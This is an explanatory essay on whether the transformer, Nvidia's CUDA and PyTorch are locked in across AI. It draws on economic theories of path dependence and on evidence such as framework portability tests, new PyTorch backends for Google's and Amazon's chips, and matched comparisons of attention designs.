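# Entrenchment of the transformer, CUDA and PyTorch in AI

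## What does it mean for an AI technology to be locked in?

Technological lock-in is a state in which no single user gains by leaving the leading technology, even if another would serve everyone better. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some standards, such as the typewriter keyboard layout, outlive the conditions that produced them. Most large artificial intelligence (AI) systems now share one family of model designs (the transformer), one company's chip software (Nvidia's CUDA) and one programming library (PyTorch). These may dominate because they are the best available, because they got ahead early and then became too useful or too expensive to leave, or both.

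A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, a GPU uses more of its transistors to process data, while an ordinary processor (a CPU) uses more to store data close at hand and control the order of operations. A kernel is a small program, tuned to a particular chip, that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform for writing kernels and other programs for its GPUs. A framework is a library, such as PyTorch, that researchers use to write and train neural networks. A transformer is a neural network design, introduced in 2017, that alternates between attention layers, which compare the words of a text with one another, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Most large language models are transformers.

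### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. Railway track is an example, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert has studied. Over half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, because the engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers have mostly favored a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won the contract, trains in much of the world might well run on wider track today.

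The QWERTY keyboard made the idea of lock-in famous. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. By the 1890s better mechanisms had removed the problem, yet the American industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributed this to touch typing, which teachers had developed on QWERTY machines. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists already knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

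David found three conditions behind this result, and each has a counterpart in AI. First, the parts of the system are interrelated. A keyboard is of little use without typists who know it, and a PyTorch program is of little use without kernels for the chip it runs on. Second, adoption has increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. Every PyTorch user who publishes code, for example, saves work for the next one. Third, some of the investment is hard to reverse, such as a typist's training or the years a company's engineers have spent tuning kernels in CUDA. This creates a switching cost, which is what a user must spend or lose to move from one technology to another.

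Switching costs can be higher for some groups than for others. Typewriter makers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive. Makers of rival machines therefore began to offer QWERTY too, which left the industry locked in to the layout but not to any one manufacturer.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

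Suppose that half of these people prefer A and half prefer B. In the payoffs that Puffert adapts from Arthur, each person gets 10 units from their preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. Someone who prefers B therefore gets 2 more units from B when the two technologies have equal numbers of adopters. A lead of 20 adopters for A cancels that difference, and once A leads by more than 20, even people who prefer B choose A. Every newcomer then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

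Until that happens, the lead drifts up and down depending on who arrives next. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, proved that with an endless supply of adopters the lead is certain to reach one limit or the other. With the payoffs above, this takes roughly 400 choices on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. The proof depends on returns that keep growing. If the benefit of extra users levels off, both technologies can survive.

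Neither technology in this model is better for people in general, so Arthur used another set of payoffs to show that an inferior one can win. In this second example, everyone has the same tastes. The payoff from adopting A is 10 + 0.1*n* and the payoff from adopting B is 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted that technology.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
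|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person compares 10 with 4 and picks A. The next compares 10.1 with 4, and the ninety-first compares 19 with 4. Each choice is sensible for the person making it. But if everyone had chosen B, each adopter from the thirty-second on would have done better than under A, and the first hundred adopters would have collected a total of 1,885 units instead of 1,495.

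Chance plays no part in this example, since A wins whatever the order of arrival. Arguments about lock-in often conflate the claim that a technology won by accident with the claim that its win left users as a whole worse off, but either can be true without the other.

### Paying people to switch

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that Arthur had left out the people most likely to fix the problem. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) points out that an owner of B who can foresee its eventual value can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Firms do behave this way. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how sellers use introductory offers and low opening prices to compete for customers they expect to hold later.

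The table implies the smallest total payment that would get newcomers to choose B, though Liebowitz and Margolis did not calculate it. If nobody has adopted A, a newcomer can get 10 from it. B's first adopter gets 4 and needs another 6 to be indifferent between the two, the next needs 5.7, and so on until the twenty-first, who gets 10 from B without a payment. The payments total 63 units. If 90 people have already adopted A, a newcomer can get 19 from it, so the payments start at 15, go to fifty people and total 382.5 units.

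Waiting has made the rescue six times as expensive, and it may no longer be worth doing. Suppose that a hundred adopters are still to come and that B's owner can charge the later ones everything they gain by not choosing A. The early campaign then costs 63 units and brings in 948, while the late one costs 382.5 and brings in only 367.5. Both calculations assume that nobody makes a counteroffer for A and that B has an owner, which is true of CUDA but not, in any useful sense, of a model design that anyone can copy from a research paper.

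Video recorders are Liebowitz and Margolis's main evidence that a market can switch away from an early leader. Sony's Betamax had been on sale for two years when VHS machines reached American shops in 1977. VHS tapes held longer recordings, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Other historians, whose work Puffert reports, found that manufacturers adopted VHS partly because they saw others adopting it. Adoption was self-reinforcing here too, but it favored a product that buyers had reason to want.

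Liebowitz and Margolis then sorted path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when two standards are equally good. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time. The third degree is an error that people could have avoided or could still correct. A better path exists, its benefits exceed the full cost of reaching it, and somebody is in a position to know this, but the market still does not take it. They considered only this last kind a market failure, and they had found no convincing example. They did not accept QWERTY as one. David had cited wartime Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious and put Dvorak's advantage at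 6% at most.

The usual answer is that the foresight they require is rare. Puffert notes that early railway builders were laying local lines and did not foresee a continental network. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objected to the classification itself. If everybody would be better off after all the costs of switching, sensible people would already have switched, so the third category is nearly empty by definition. David defines lock-in as a stable state that a system leaves only when an outside shock changes the situation. Switching costs can be a good reason to stay, even if a different early choice would have avoided them.

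Britain's undersized coal wagons are about the closest example of a third-degree case. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the savings would have come only after most of the old wagons were gone, and the railways would have had to compensate the collieries, which owned many of them. Nothing changed until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. The obstacle was divided ownership, and more foresight by the railways would not have removed it.

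### The hardware lottery

Economists wrote about products and standards. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, applied a similar argument to research. She used the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network itself. Researchers had most of the necessary parts by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections after each error, dates in her account from 1963, and in 1989 researchers combined it with the layered image-recognition networks that later became standard. Neural networks took about three more decades to gain broad acceptance. Training one consists largely of multiplying matrices, which can be split into many small calculations that run side by side. The CPUs of the time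 worked through instructions more or less in sequence and had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, so training networks of many layers wasn't feasible. A few groups built parallel machines in the 1980s, but most of those that went into operation were better suited to the logic-based programs that then dominated AI. So were LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students learned, which handled logical rules well but were clumsy for neural networks.

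GPUs, chips made for video games, ended the wait. Manufacturers had developed them to draw images, but in the 2000s researchers found that they were also very good at multiplying matrices. Hooker illustrates the difference with two papers. One from 2012 used 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats, and one from the following year did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is weaker evidence for lock-in, because neural networks did eventually succeed, through the kind of outside shock that David had in mind. There is also a selection problem, since historians can recognize neural networks as a good idea that was unlucky only because they later succeeded. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, but she gives a more recent hint. Capsule networks, an unusual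 design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on chips optimized for matrix multiplication.

The lottery also does not show that today's winners are undeserving. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the transformer's good fit with GPUs attracted investment and tools but proves nothing about the quality of its rivals. Writing in Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind consider whether deep learning won fairly, because it kept improving as computers grew, but they are not fully persuaded. They argue that researchers avoid unusual hardware because it lacks software, and that this avoidance keeps the software from being written, so the alternatives never get a proper trial.

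### Three levels of paradigm

People who ask whether AI is stuck in a paradigm, meaning the shared approach of a field, can have very different things in mind. The broadest is deep learning, the practice of training many-layered neural networks on data. Within it lies the large language model, a network that learns mainly by predicting text. The narrowest is the transformer, one particular design for such a network. (The nesting is not perfect, since transformers also process images and sound.)

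A language model with a different internal design would replace the transformer without changing the other two levels. If it also consisted mostly of matrix multiplication, it could run on the same GPUs, and much of the existing software would still be useful. Hooker's warning applies most strongly to ideas outside deep learning, or at least outside matrix multiplication, because they might need different chips as well as different programs. Evidence that one level is easy to replace is therefore only weak evidence that the level above it is too.

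### Three tests

The economics suggests three things to check before calling any of these technologies locked in. One is whether early accidents mattered, that is, whether a different technology would have won if events had come in a different order. An early lead is not enough to show that they did, since Betamax had an early lead over VHS and still lost.

Another question is how much switching costs now, and for whom. Switching alone can cost a user far more than switching along with everyone else. A rival may also be able to spare users most of the expense by making its product work with what they already have, as the typewriter makers did.

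The hardest question to settle is whether the alternative is better. In Arthur's example, B looks worse than A to every newcomer because B has had no chance to improve. Comparing two technologies as they stand today therefore favors the one with more users. But, as Liebowitz and Margolis complained about electric cars, it is impossible to refute the claim that a neglected technology would have been better with equal investment. The most useful evidence comes from trials that give both technologies similar resources, at a scale large enough for their advantages to show.

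## How strongly do CUDA and PyTorch hold AI developers?

Most AI programmers use PyTorch and rarely write CUDA code themselves. They rely on Nvidia because of the software underneath PyTorch, so how hard it is to switch to another chip depends on how much of that software somebody has already rebuilt for it.

### From a line of code to a chip

The tensor processing unit (TPU) is an AI chip that Google designed. An example program in Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* multiplies two matrices with the line `torch.matmul(x, y)`. The same line works on an Nvidia GPU if the programmer changes the device name from `tpu` to `cuda`.

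To multiply matrices, PyTorch checks which device holds them and looks up the version of the operation for that device. On an Nvidia GPU, that version usually calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of linear algebra routines. cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one to suit the size of the matrices and the format of the numbers.

The choice matters because fetching numbers from memory can take longer than multiplying them. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the standard method needs about 69 billion multiplications, and each number is used in 4,096 of them. A good kernel copies small blocks of both matrices into fast memory on the chip and reuses each number many times before fetching more. The best block size depends on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one chip may be slow on another or not run at all.

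Nvidia's compiler translates kernels into PTX, a low-level language for its GPUs, and then into instructions for a particular chip. Few programmers write PTX. Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did, according to a Wired article by Sheon Han that Slashdot's *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company* quotes.

| Layer | On an Nvidia GPU | What a move to another chip requires |
|---|---|---|
| Program | PyTorch code that names `cuda` as its device | A new device name, plus changes wherever the code assumes Nvidia |
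| Framework | PyTorch's built-in support for Nvidia | A backend, meaning software that connects PyTorch to the new chip |
| Library | cuBLAS and others | Routines for the same operations and number formats |
| Kernel | CUDA code, occasionally PTX | Rewriting and retuning |
| Compiler | Nvidia's own | A compiler for the new chip |
| Hardware | Nvidia GPUs | Buying or renting different chips |

A chipmaker can do most of the work of porting software to its chips just once, for all its customers, except for the kernels that customers wrote themselves. A startup that uses only standard PyTorch operations may therefore find it easy to switch, while a laboratory with years of hand-tuned CUDA code does not.

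### Why CUDA's lead reinforces itself

Nvidia developed CUDA before neural networks became popular in the 2010s, so it already had the tools to run them. In the early 2000s Ian Buck, then a doctoral student at Stanford, created Brook, a language for general calculations on graphics chips. Nvidia hired Buck, and he led the development of CUDA with John Nickolls.

Software from other companies then added to Nvidia's lead. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* that Nvidia's GPUs were already the preferred hardware for AI research when Meta (then Facebook) created PyTorch in 2016, so Meta designed PyTorch to work with them. New PyTorch features tended to run first and best on Nvidia's chips, which gave researchers a reason to buy them. Engineers learned CUDA because employers used it, so employers could count on finding engineers who knew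 it.

Han describes CUDA as a nested bundle of libraries, in which each function saves nanoseconds on a single operation. No single function is decisive, but the libraries are hard to copy because a rival needs hundreds of functions to be fast and correct. AMD and Intel sell chips with competitive specifications, but Han reports that their software has suffered from bugs, compatibility problems and weak adoption. Weak adoption also makes the bugs harder to fix, because there are fewer users to find them.

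Luck and merit are difficult to separate in CUDA's success. Nvidia did not know in the early 2000s that neural networks would need the kind of arithmetic its chips did well. But it kept improving CUDA for two decades, and it is reasonable for customers to pick the better-tested software.

### How PyTorch displaced TensorFlow

Google released its own framework, TensorFlow, in 2015, before PyTorch came out. Researchers still left TensorFlow for PyTorch, even though one of the world's largest AI companies backed TensorFlow.

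Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, searched the main archive of papers on language processing for mentions of software libraries. Over time, researchers concentrated more heavily on whichever framework led, but they kept leaving old leaders for new ones. The team also interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. One gave a reason consistent with Arthur's model: "everybody uses PyTorch, so now I use PyTorch too."

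Switching was easy because both frameworks used Python and ran on Nvidia GPUs, so researchers didn't need a new language or a new chip. They also had little old code to keep, so those who started afresh every few months could do so in a different framework. Some interviewees remembered writing software from scratch for each project, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers.

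Developers also had reasons to leave TensorFlow. It originally made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it, while PyTorch ran each line immediately, which made mistakes easier to find. Google later adopted the same approach in TensorFlow 2, but many users then had to revise their old programs. For some of them, moving to PyTorch probably took little more work.

Google itself now treats PyTorch as the framework to support. Its engineers called PyTorch "the #1 ML framework" in *TorchTPU* (2026), a set of slides from April. Сизов (2026) reported in *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* that Google also updated LiteRT in October to work better with PyTorch programs. LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for phones and laptops. TensorFlow survives in older products, whose owners would have more code to rewrite if they switched than a researcher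 starting a new project.

This is good evidence that a framework with a rich owner can lose its lead. It is much weaker evidence that CUDA could, because developers who left TensorFlow kept using Nvidia's chips and the software Nvidia had written for them.

### The software lottery

After hearing interviewees describe the influence of tools, Gururaja and colleagues proposed a "software lottery", by analogy with Hooker's hardware lottery. Researchers tend to choose methods that popular software makes easy, so ideas that fit the software spread further. One interviewee said, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do."

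Shared tools brought large benefits. Interviewees reported that new students needed a few weeks to get started, down from six months. The tools also made it easier to check and reuse other people's work. Some interviewees described good software as a kind of hidden funding, because it let a group attempt projects it could not otherwise have afforded.

But the same tools made unconventional work harder by comparison, since a researcher whose idea did not fit them had to build new infrastructure and still compete on the usual benchmarks. Shared code also spread mistakes. One interviewee had used a popular evaluation program whose unstated assumption about its input greatly inflated the scores on a well-known dataset.

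In these interviews, Python is the clearest case of lock-in. Several mid-career researchers strongly disliked it, and one called it "a horrible language". Even its fiercest critics used it for most of their research, because the well-supported tools were in Python and other researchers used it.

The interviews cannot show how many good ideas have failed because of the software lottery. All 26 people had published at least three papers, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave up before then, and none worked at a non-Western institution.

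### What moving cost in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how well PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer Google framework, moved between chips. From each framework they took the 20 most-used functions and a random sample of the rest, for a total of 63 to 65. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

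| Framework | Functions that passed every test on the GPU | Functions that passed every test on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

About 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least one test on the TPU. The 20 most-used functions failed slightly more often than the whole sample. Across the frameworks, the most common reason for failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip.

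Of the PyTorch functions that did work, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.157 milliseconds to 948, or about 6,000 times. In JAX, which Google had designed with TPUs in mind, 91.8% of functions ran faster on the TPU. The hardware was evidently capable, and most of PyTorch's trouble came from the software between it and the TPU.

The slowdowns are larger than a real project would have seen. Each test was very short, so a fixed delay for compiling code or moving data could take much longer than the calculation itself, whereas a training run spreads that delay over days or weeks. The failures are harder to discount, but the study used PyTorch 1.12 and PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that connected PyTorch to Google's compiler, and both are now outdated. In May 2026 PyTorch's developers announced that a new backend would replace the add-on.

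### PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips

That backend is TorchTPU, which Google released as open source on October 20, 2026. On the same day, Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, a similar backend for its Trainium chips. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists three successive PyTorch implementations for its AI chips, from 2019, 2022 and 2025. The first could only run trained models. The second could also train them, but it relied on the same kind of compiler as PyTorch/XLA.

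The new backends support both of PyTorch's execution modes. In eager mode, the chip runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, which suits research and debugging. In compiled mode, PyTorch translates many operations together, which usually makes them run faster.

Amazon's announcement, *Introducing TorchNeuron* (2026), shows a training program whose only change is sending the model to a device named `neuron`. Code that uses PyTorch's general commands for AI chips needs no change, and a compiled model needs one extra line to name the backend. Google and Meta make a similar promise in *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026), and Google's slides show programmers replacing `cuda` with `tpu`.

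Amazon is also removing code from PyTorch itself that ties the framework to particular chips, according to *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), an article on the company's website. This may matter more in the long run than TorchNeuron, because every other chipmaker will benefit from it.

Both companies are in effect covering their customers' switching costs, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a promising technology to do. Some of those costs remain, because a customer's own CUDA kernels do not run on either chip. Developers who need custom kernels on Trainium must write them with Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* points out that the kernel layer on TPUs also remains specific to Google's chip. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) adds that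 some models may need a different design to get the most from a TPU.

Amazon supports its claims with a demonstration in which engineers ran the same training program on a conventional chip and on Trainium, and the model learned the same things at the same rate. Amazon also tests each new version of TorchNeuron on hundreds of thousands of models. These are useful checks that the software works, but a buyer would still want an independent comparison of speed and cost, ideally one that repeated the 2023 tests.

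Meta's use of TPUs is stronger evidence, because it involves real customers. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026 that Google's chips run AI models in production at Meta through a PyTorch version of SGLang, a program for serving trained models. SGLang had previously needed JAX to run on TPUs. But Meta created PyTorch and helped develop TorchTPU, so it has far more of the expertise needed to do this than most companies.

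Reports on both launches often estimated that 85% of AI depends on PyTorch, but disagreed on what this was a share of. Schultz applies the figure to AI researchers and developers, without giving a source. Wheatley writes of more than 85% of all AI applications and attributes this only to "some accounts". These two shares can be very different, especially when one person uses several frameworks. PyTorch is clearly dominant, but the figure is too poorly documented to establish by how much.

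### Can AI agents do the porting?

AI agents that write code might remove much of the remaining work of switching away from CUDA. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that its agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* repeats the claim and includes several replies. Nvidia replied that developers rely on CUDA's libraries more every year and that it uses agents to build CUDA faster.

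Others doubt that writing the code was ever the main difficulty. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells software that works across different chips, calls the hype "very overblown" because most of the effort goes into tuning. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, thinks the bottleneck is checking that the code is correct. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) expects a similar shift across software engineering, from writing code by hand to specifying and verifying it.

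Kernels are easier to verify than most software. An agent can run a new kernel and PyTorch's existing version on the same numbers, compare their answers and speed, and try again thousands of times. Small differences in rounding complicate the comparison, because somebody has to decide which ones are harmless. They accounted for around 20% of PyTorch's failures on the TPU in Mince and colleagues' tests.

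The ten-hour figure doesn't show how much of CUDA the agents replaced. Judging that would require knowing what share of CUDA's operations the new software covers and how fast it runs compared with hand-tuned code. The 2023 sorting test illustrates how software can give the right answer and still be useless. Agents can also help Nvidia as much as its rivals. In November 2025, PyTorch's developers introduced KernelFalcon, an agent system designed to write kernels for GPUs. Models may be better at CUDA than at the languages used for newer chips, because they have been trained on more public examples of it.

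But a rival does not have to match all of CUDA. A company that runs one model for millions of users needs only the operations in that model, and a small saving on each answer can pay for a lot of tuning. Agents therefore threaten Nvidia soonest in inference, the running of trained models. Marshall Choy of the chip startup Rebellions claims that CUDA "is no longer a factor" there, but his company is trying to sell chips to these customers.

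Nvidia's sales cannot show how strongly CUDA holds developers, since customers may buy its chips because they feel trapped or because they think the chips are the best. Sales also rise with demand for AI, whatever happens to switching costs, and a shortage of one company's chips can push buyers toward another's. Amazon's custom chip business has passed $25 billion a year in revenue, by the company's own account, while Nvidia has remained dominant. A more informative measure would be the discount customers demand before they will accept an equally fast chip from another company. If TorchTPU and TorchNeuron work as promised, that discount should shrink.

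### Who controls the standard?

CUDA and PyTorch are both standards that thousands of programmers write for, but they have different kinds of owner. Nvidia controls CUDA and sells the chips it runs on, so every new CUDA program makes those chips more valuable. In 2022, Meta handed PyTorch over to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects. Any chipmaker can connect its hardware to PyTorch through an official extension point, as Amazon did. PyTorch's developers have also introduced a shared testing system for backends that outside companies maintain.

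A common standard at one layer can make developers less dependent on the layer below. Suppose there are 1,000 AI programs and four kinds of chip. If programmers write directly for the chips, they need 4,000 versions to run every program on every chip. If they all write for PyTorch, they need 1,000 programs and four backends, one for each kind of chip. The maker of a fifth chip can then support all 1,000 programs by writing one backend, without anyone having to rewrite a program.

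Amazon and Google are offering PyTorch on their own chips because developers already know it, much as rival typewriter makers adopted QWERTY because typists knew it. If they succeed, Nvidia's position will weaken and PyTorch's will strengthen, since chipmakers as well as developers will have built their software around it.

Openness alone is not enough to displace CUDA. OpenCL, an open standard, has let programmers write for several companies' chips since 2009 without doing so. It competed with CUDA at the same layer, so users had to give up Nvidia's tuned libraries to adopt it. PyTorch sits above that layer, so its users can keep those libraries on Nvidia's chips while trying another company's chips.

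The arrangement works best for programs built from operations that every backend already handles well. A new kind of model may need an operation that is slow until somebody writes a special kernel for it. Each chip needs its own kernel, so the model's inventors will probably start with Nvidia.

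## Is the transformer dominant on merit, and can another architecture displace it?

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. Each step depends on the one before, which leaves much of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer processes every position in a text at once, using large matrix multiplications. Developers could therefore train it on far more text, and its performance kept improving as they did.

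An early lead can't explain why the transformer also won in image recognition, where convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small patterns, used to dominate. Fishman and Hancox-Li reported in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) that transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark. Researchers had also looked hard for alternatives, but Gwern, an independent writer who catalogs attempts to reduce the computation attention requires, concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

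Fishman and Hancox-Li nevertheless consider machine learning extremely path-dependent. Researchers have mature software for neural networks, years of intuition about how to train them and a large audience for the results. Anyone who tries another approach lacks all three, so they say "the dice are loaded". Their example is a Bayesian method, which reasons explicitly with probabilities, competing against neural networks, so their argument, like Hooker's, applies most directly to rivals of deep learning as a whole.

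Some of the vision transformer's apparent advantage over convolutional networks came from other engineering improvements that arrived with it. When researchers added some of these improvements to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive again on large image datasets.

The fairest comparisons use models of the same size, with the same data and equal tuning. But they measure merit only on today's chips, so they cannot rule out a hardware lottery, in which an architecture wins because it suits the available hardware.

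### Full attention and linear attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In full attention, the model gives each token three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. It then averages their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, so 1,000 tokens need half a million and a million tokens need 500 billion. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, points to a proof that this quadratic growth is inherent in full attention and that better programming can't remove it. (The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory.)

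Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a single matrix, S, whose size never changes. The plain version updates it for each token *t* like this:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Here kₜ is the token's key and vₜ is its value. Their product is a matrix that links the two, and the model adds it to S. To look something up, the model multiplies S by a query.

In the large model Kimi K3, each such matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 numbers, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A simple full attention head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than the matrix after 64 tokens. Modern full attention layers share or compress what they store, so they take more tokens to reach that point.

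The plain update has an obvious weakness. Suppose that a text gives a temperature as 4 degrees and later corrects it to 9, and that the model stores both under the same key. Since the update only adds, a lookup returns 13. The delta rule fixes this by first removing some of what the matrix holds under that key:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. If the key has length 1, a lookup after the second reading returns 9 when βₜ is 1 and 6.5 when βₜ is 0.5.

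Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also makes old information fade:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the matrix by its own factor between 0 and 1. After 100 tokens, a row with a constant factor of 0.99 keeps about 37% of its old content, while one with a factor of 0.9 keeps almost nothing. The model can therefore hold some kinds of information much longer than others.

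A fixed-size matrix still can't store everything. In 128 dimensions, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. When keys overlap, correcting one value disturbs others, as *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) explains. Linear attention is therefore weakest at exact recall from long texts, which full attention does well.

The delta rule is also a small example of the hardware lottery. It dates from 1960, and in 2021 researchers applied it to linear attention with good results, in a design called DeltaNet. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) recounts that DeltaNet attracted little interest because it ran inefficiently, until later work found a better way to compute it. The new algorithm came about three years after DeltaNet and required no new chips.

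### A matched comparison

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, ran the kind of test needed to help resolve the dispute. They trained a full attention model and a hybrid model with three KDA layers for every full attention layer, using the same 1.4 trillion tokens and the same training recipe for both. Each model had 48 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and used 3 billion of them for each token.

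| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames (combining facts from several documents) | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid scored higher on most of the tests, though full attention did better on three of the eight long-text tests. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values, and with a million tokens of context it could generate text up to six times as fast. At lengths of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the two models processed text at about the same speed, so companies whose prompts were mostly short had much less to gain from switching.

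The tuning favored full attention in one way and the hybrid in another. In a separate series of smaller runs, the team searched for the best training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid. But it also tried several versions of the hybrid before choosing one. The chosen version left out the usual method of encoding each token's position in the full attention layers. With that method restored, the hybrid's average on long texts fell to 51.8, slightly below full attention. Its advantage on long texts therefore came from linear attention combined with other changes.

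### MiniMax's reversals

MiniMax, another Chinese company, had already abandoned a hybrid. Its Text-01 and M1 models mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, an earlier kind of linear attention, but their successor, M2, went back to full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The early hybrid looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which an answer depends on linking several facts. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses it might miss.

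The software was also immature. Many linear attention programs spent more time waiting for memory than calculating. MiniMax still needed to make linear attention work with prefix caching, which saves the processed beginning of a conversation for reuse, and with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little computation and has the main model check them together.

| Reason for returning to full attention | What it suggests |
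|---|---|
| Weak multi-hop reasoning at scale | A worse product |
| Slow kernels, and no mature caching or speculative decoding | Lock-in, since full attention had years of engineering behind it |
| Greater sensitivity to low-precision numbers | Partly a worse product, partly missing engineering |
| Large, expensive experiments needed to find hidden flaws | A switching cost, even if the new design is better |

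Sun called evaluation the main bottleneck and thought the infrastructure problems were solvable, so the decision seems to have rested mostly on quality or doubts about quality. Such doubts favor full attention, because a company already knows how it behaves at scale and must pay to learn the same about an alternative.

M2's developers also met a form of path dependence inside the model. They tried to convert a model trained with full attention into a hybrid in which some attention covered only nearby tokens, but its performance dropped as texts got longer. Their explanation was that the model had learned early in training how to find distant information, and that later training could hardly change how it did so.

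MiniMax reversed again with M3 in 2026, this time choosing sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selected set of earlier tokens. A small component scores blocks of 128 tokens across the whole text and picks 16 of them. The model then applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 (Lai, Xu et al., 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*).

In a matched test with 109 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the sparse model learned at almost exactly the same rate as one with full attention. Converting an existing model worked this time too. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 45.9 on one long-text benchmark, against 46.5 for full attention, and 72.1 against 72.0 on another. At a million tokens, sparse attention needed 28.4 times less calculation, but the measured speedups were 14.2 times for reading text and 7.6 times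 for writing it. The scoring component still has to check every earlier token, so the amount of calculation still grows quadratically, though it is much smaller than with full attention. By the paper's formula, this check accounts for almost 90% of the remaining attention calculation at a million tokens.

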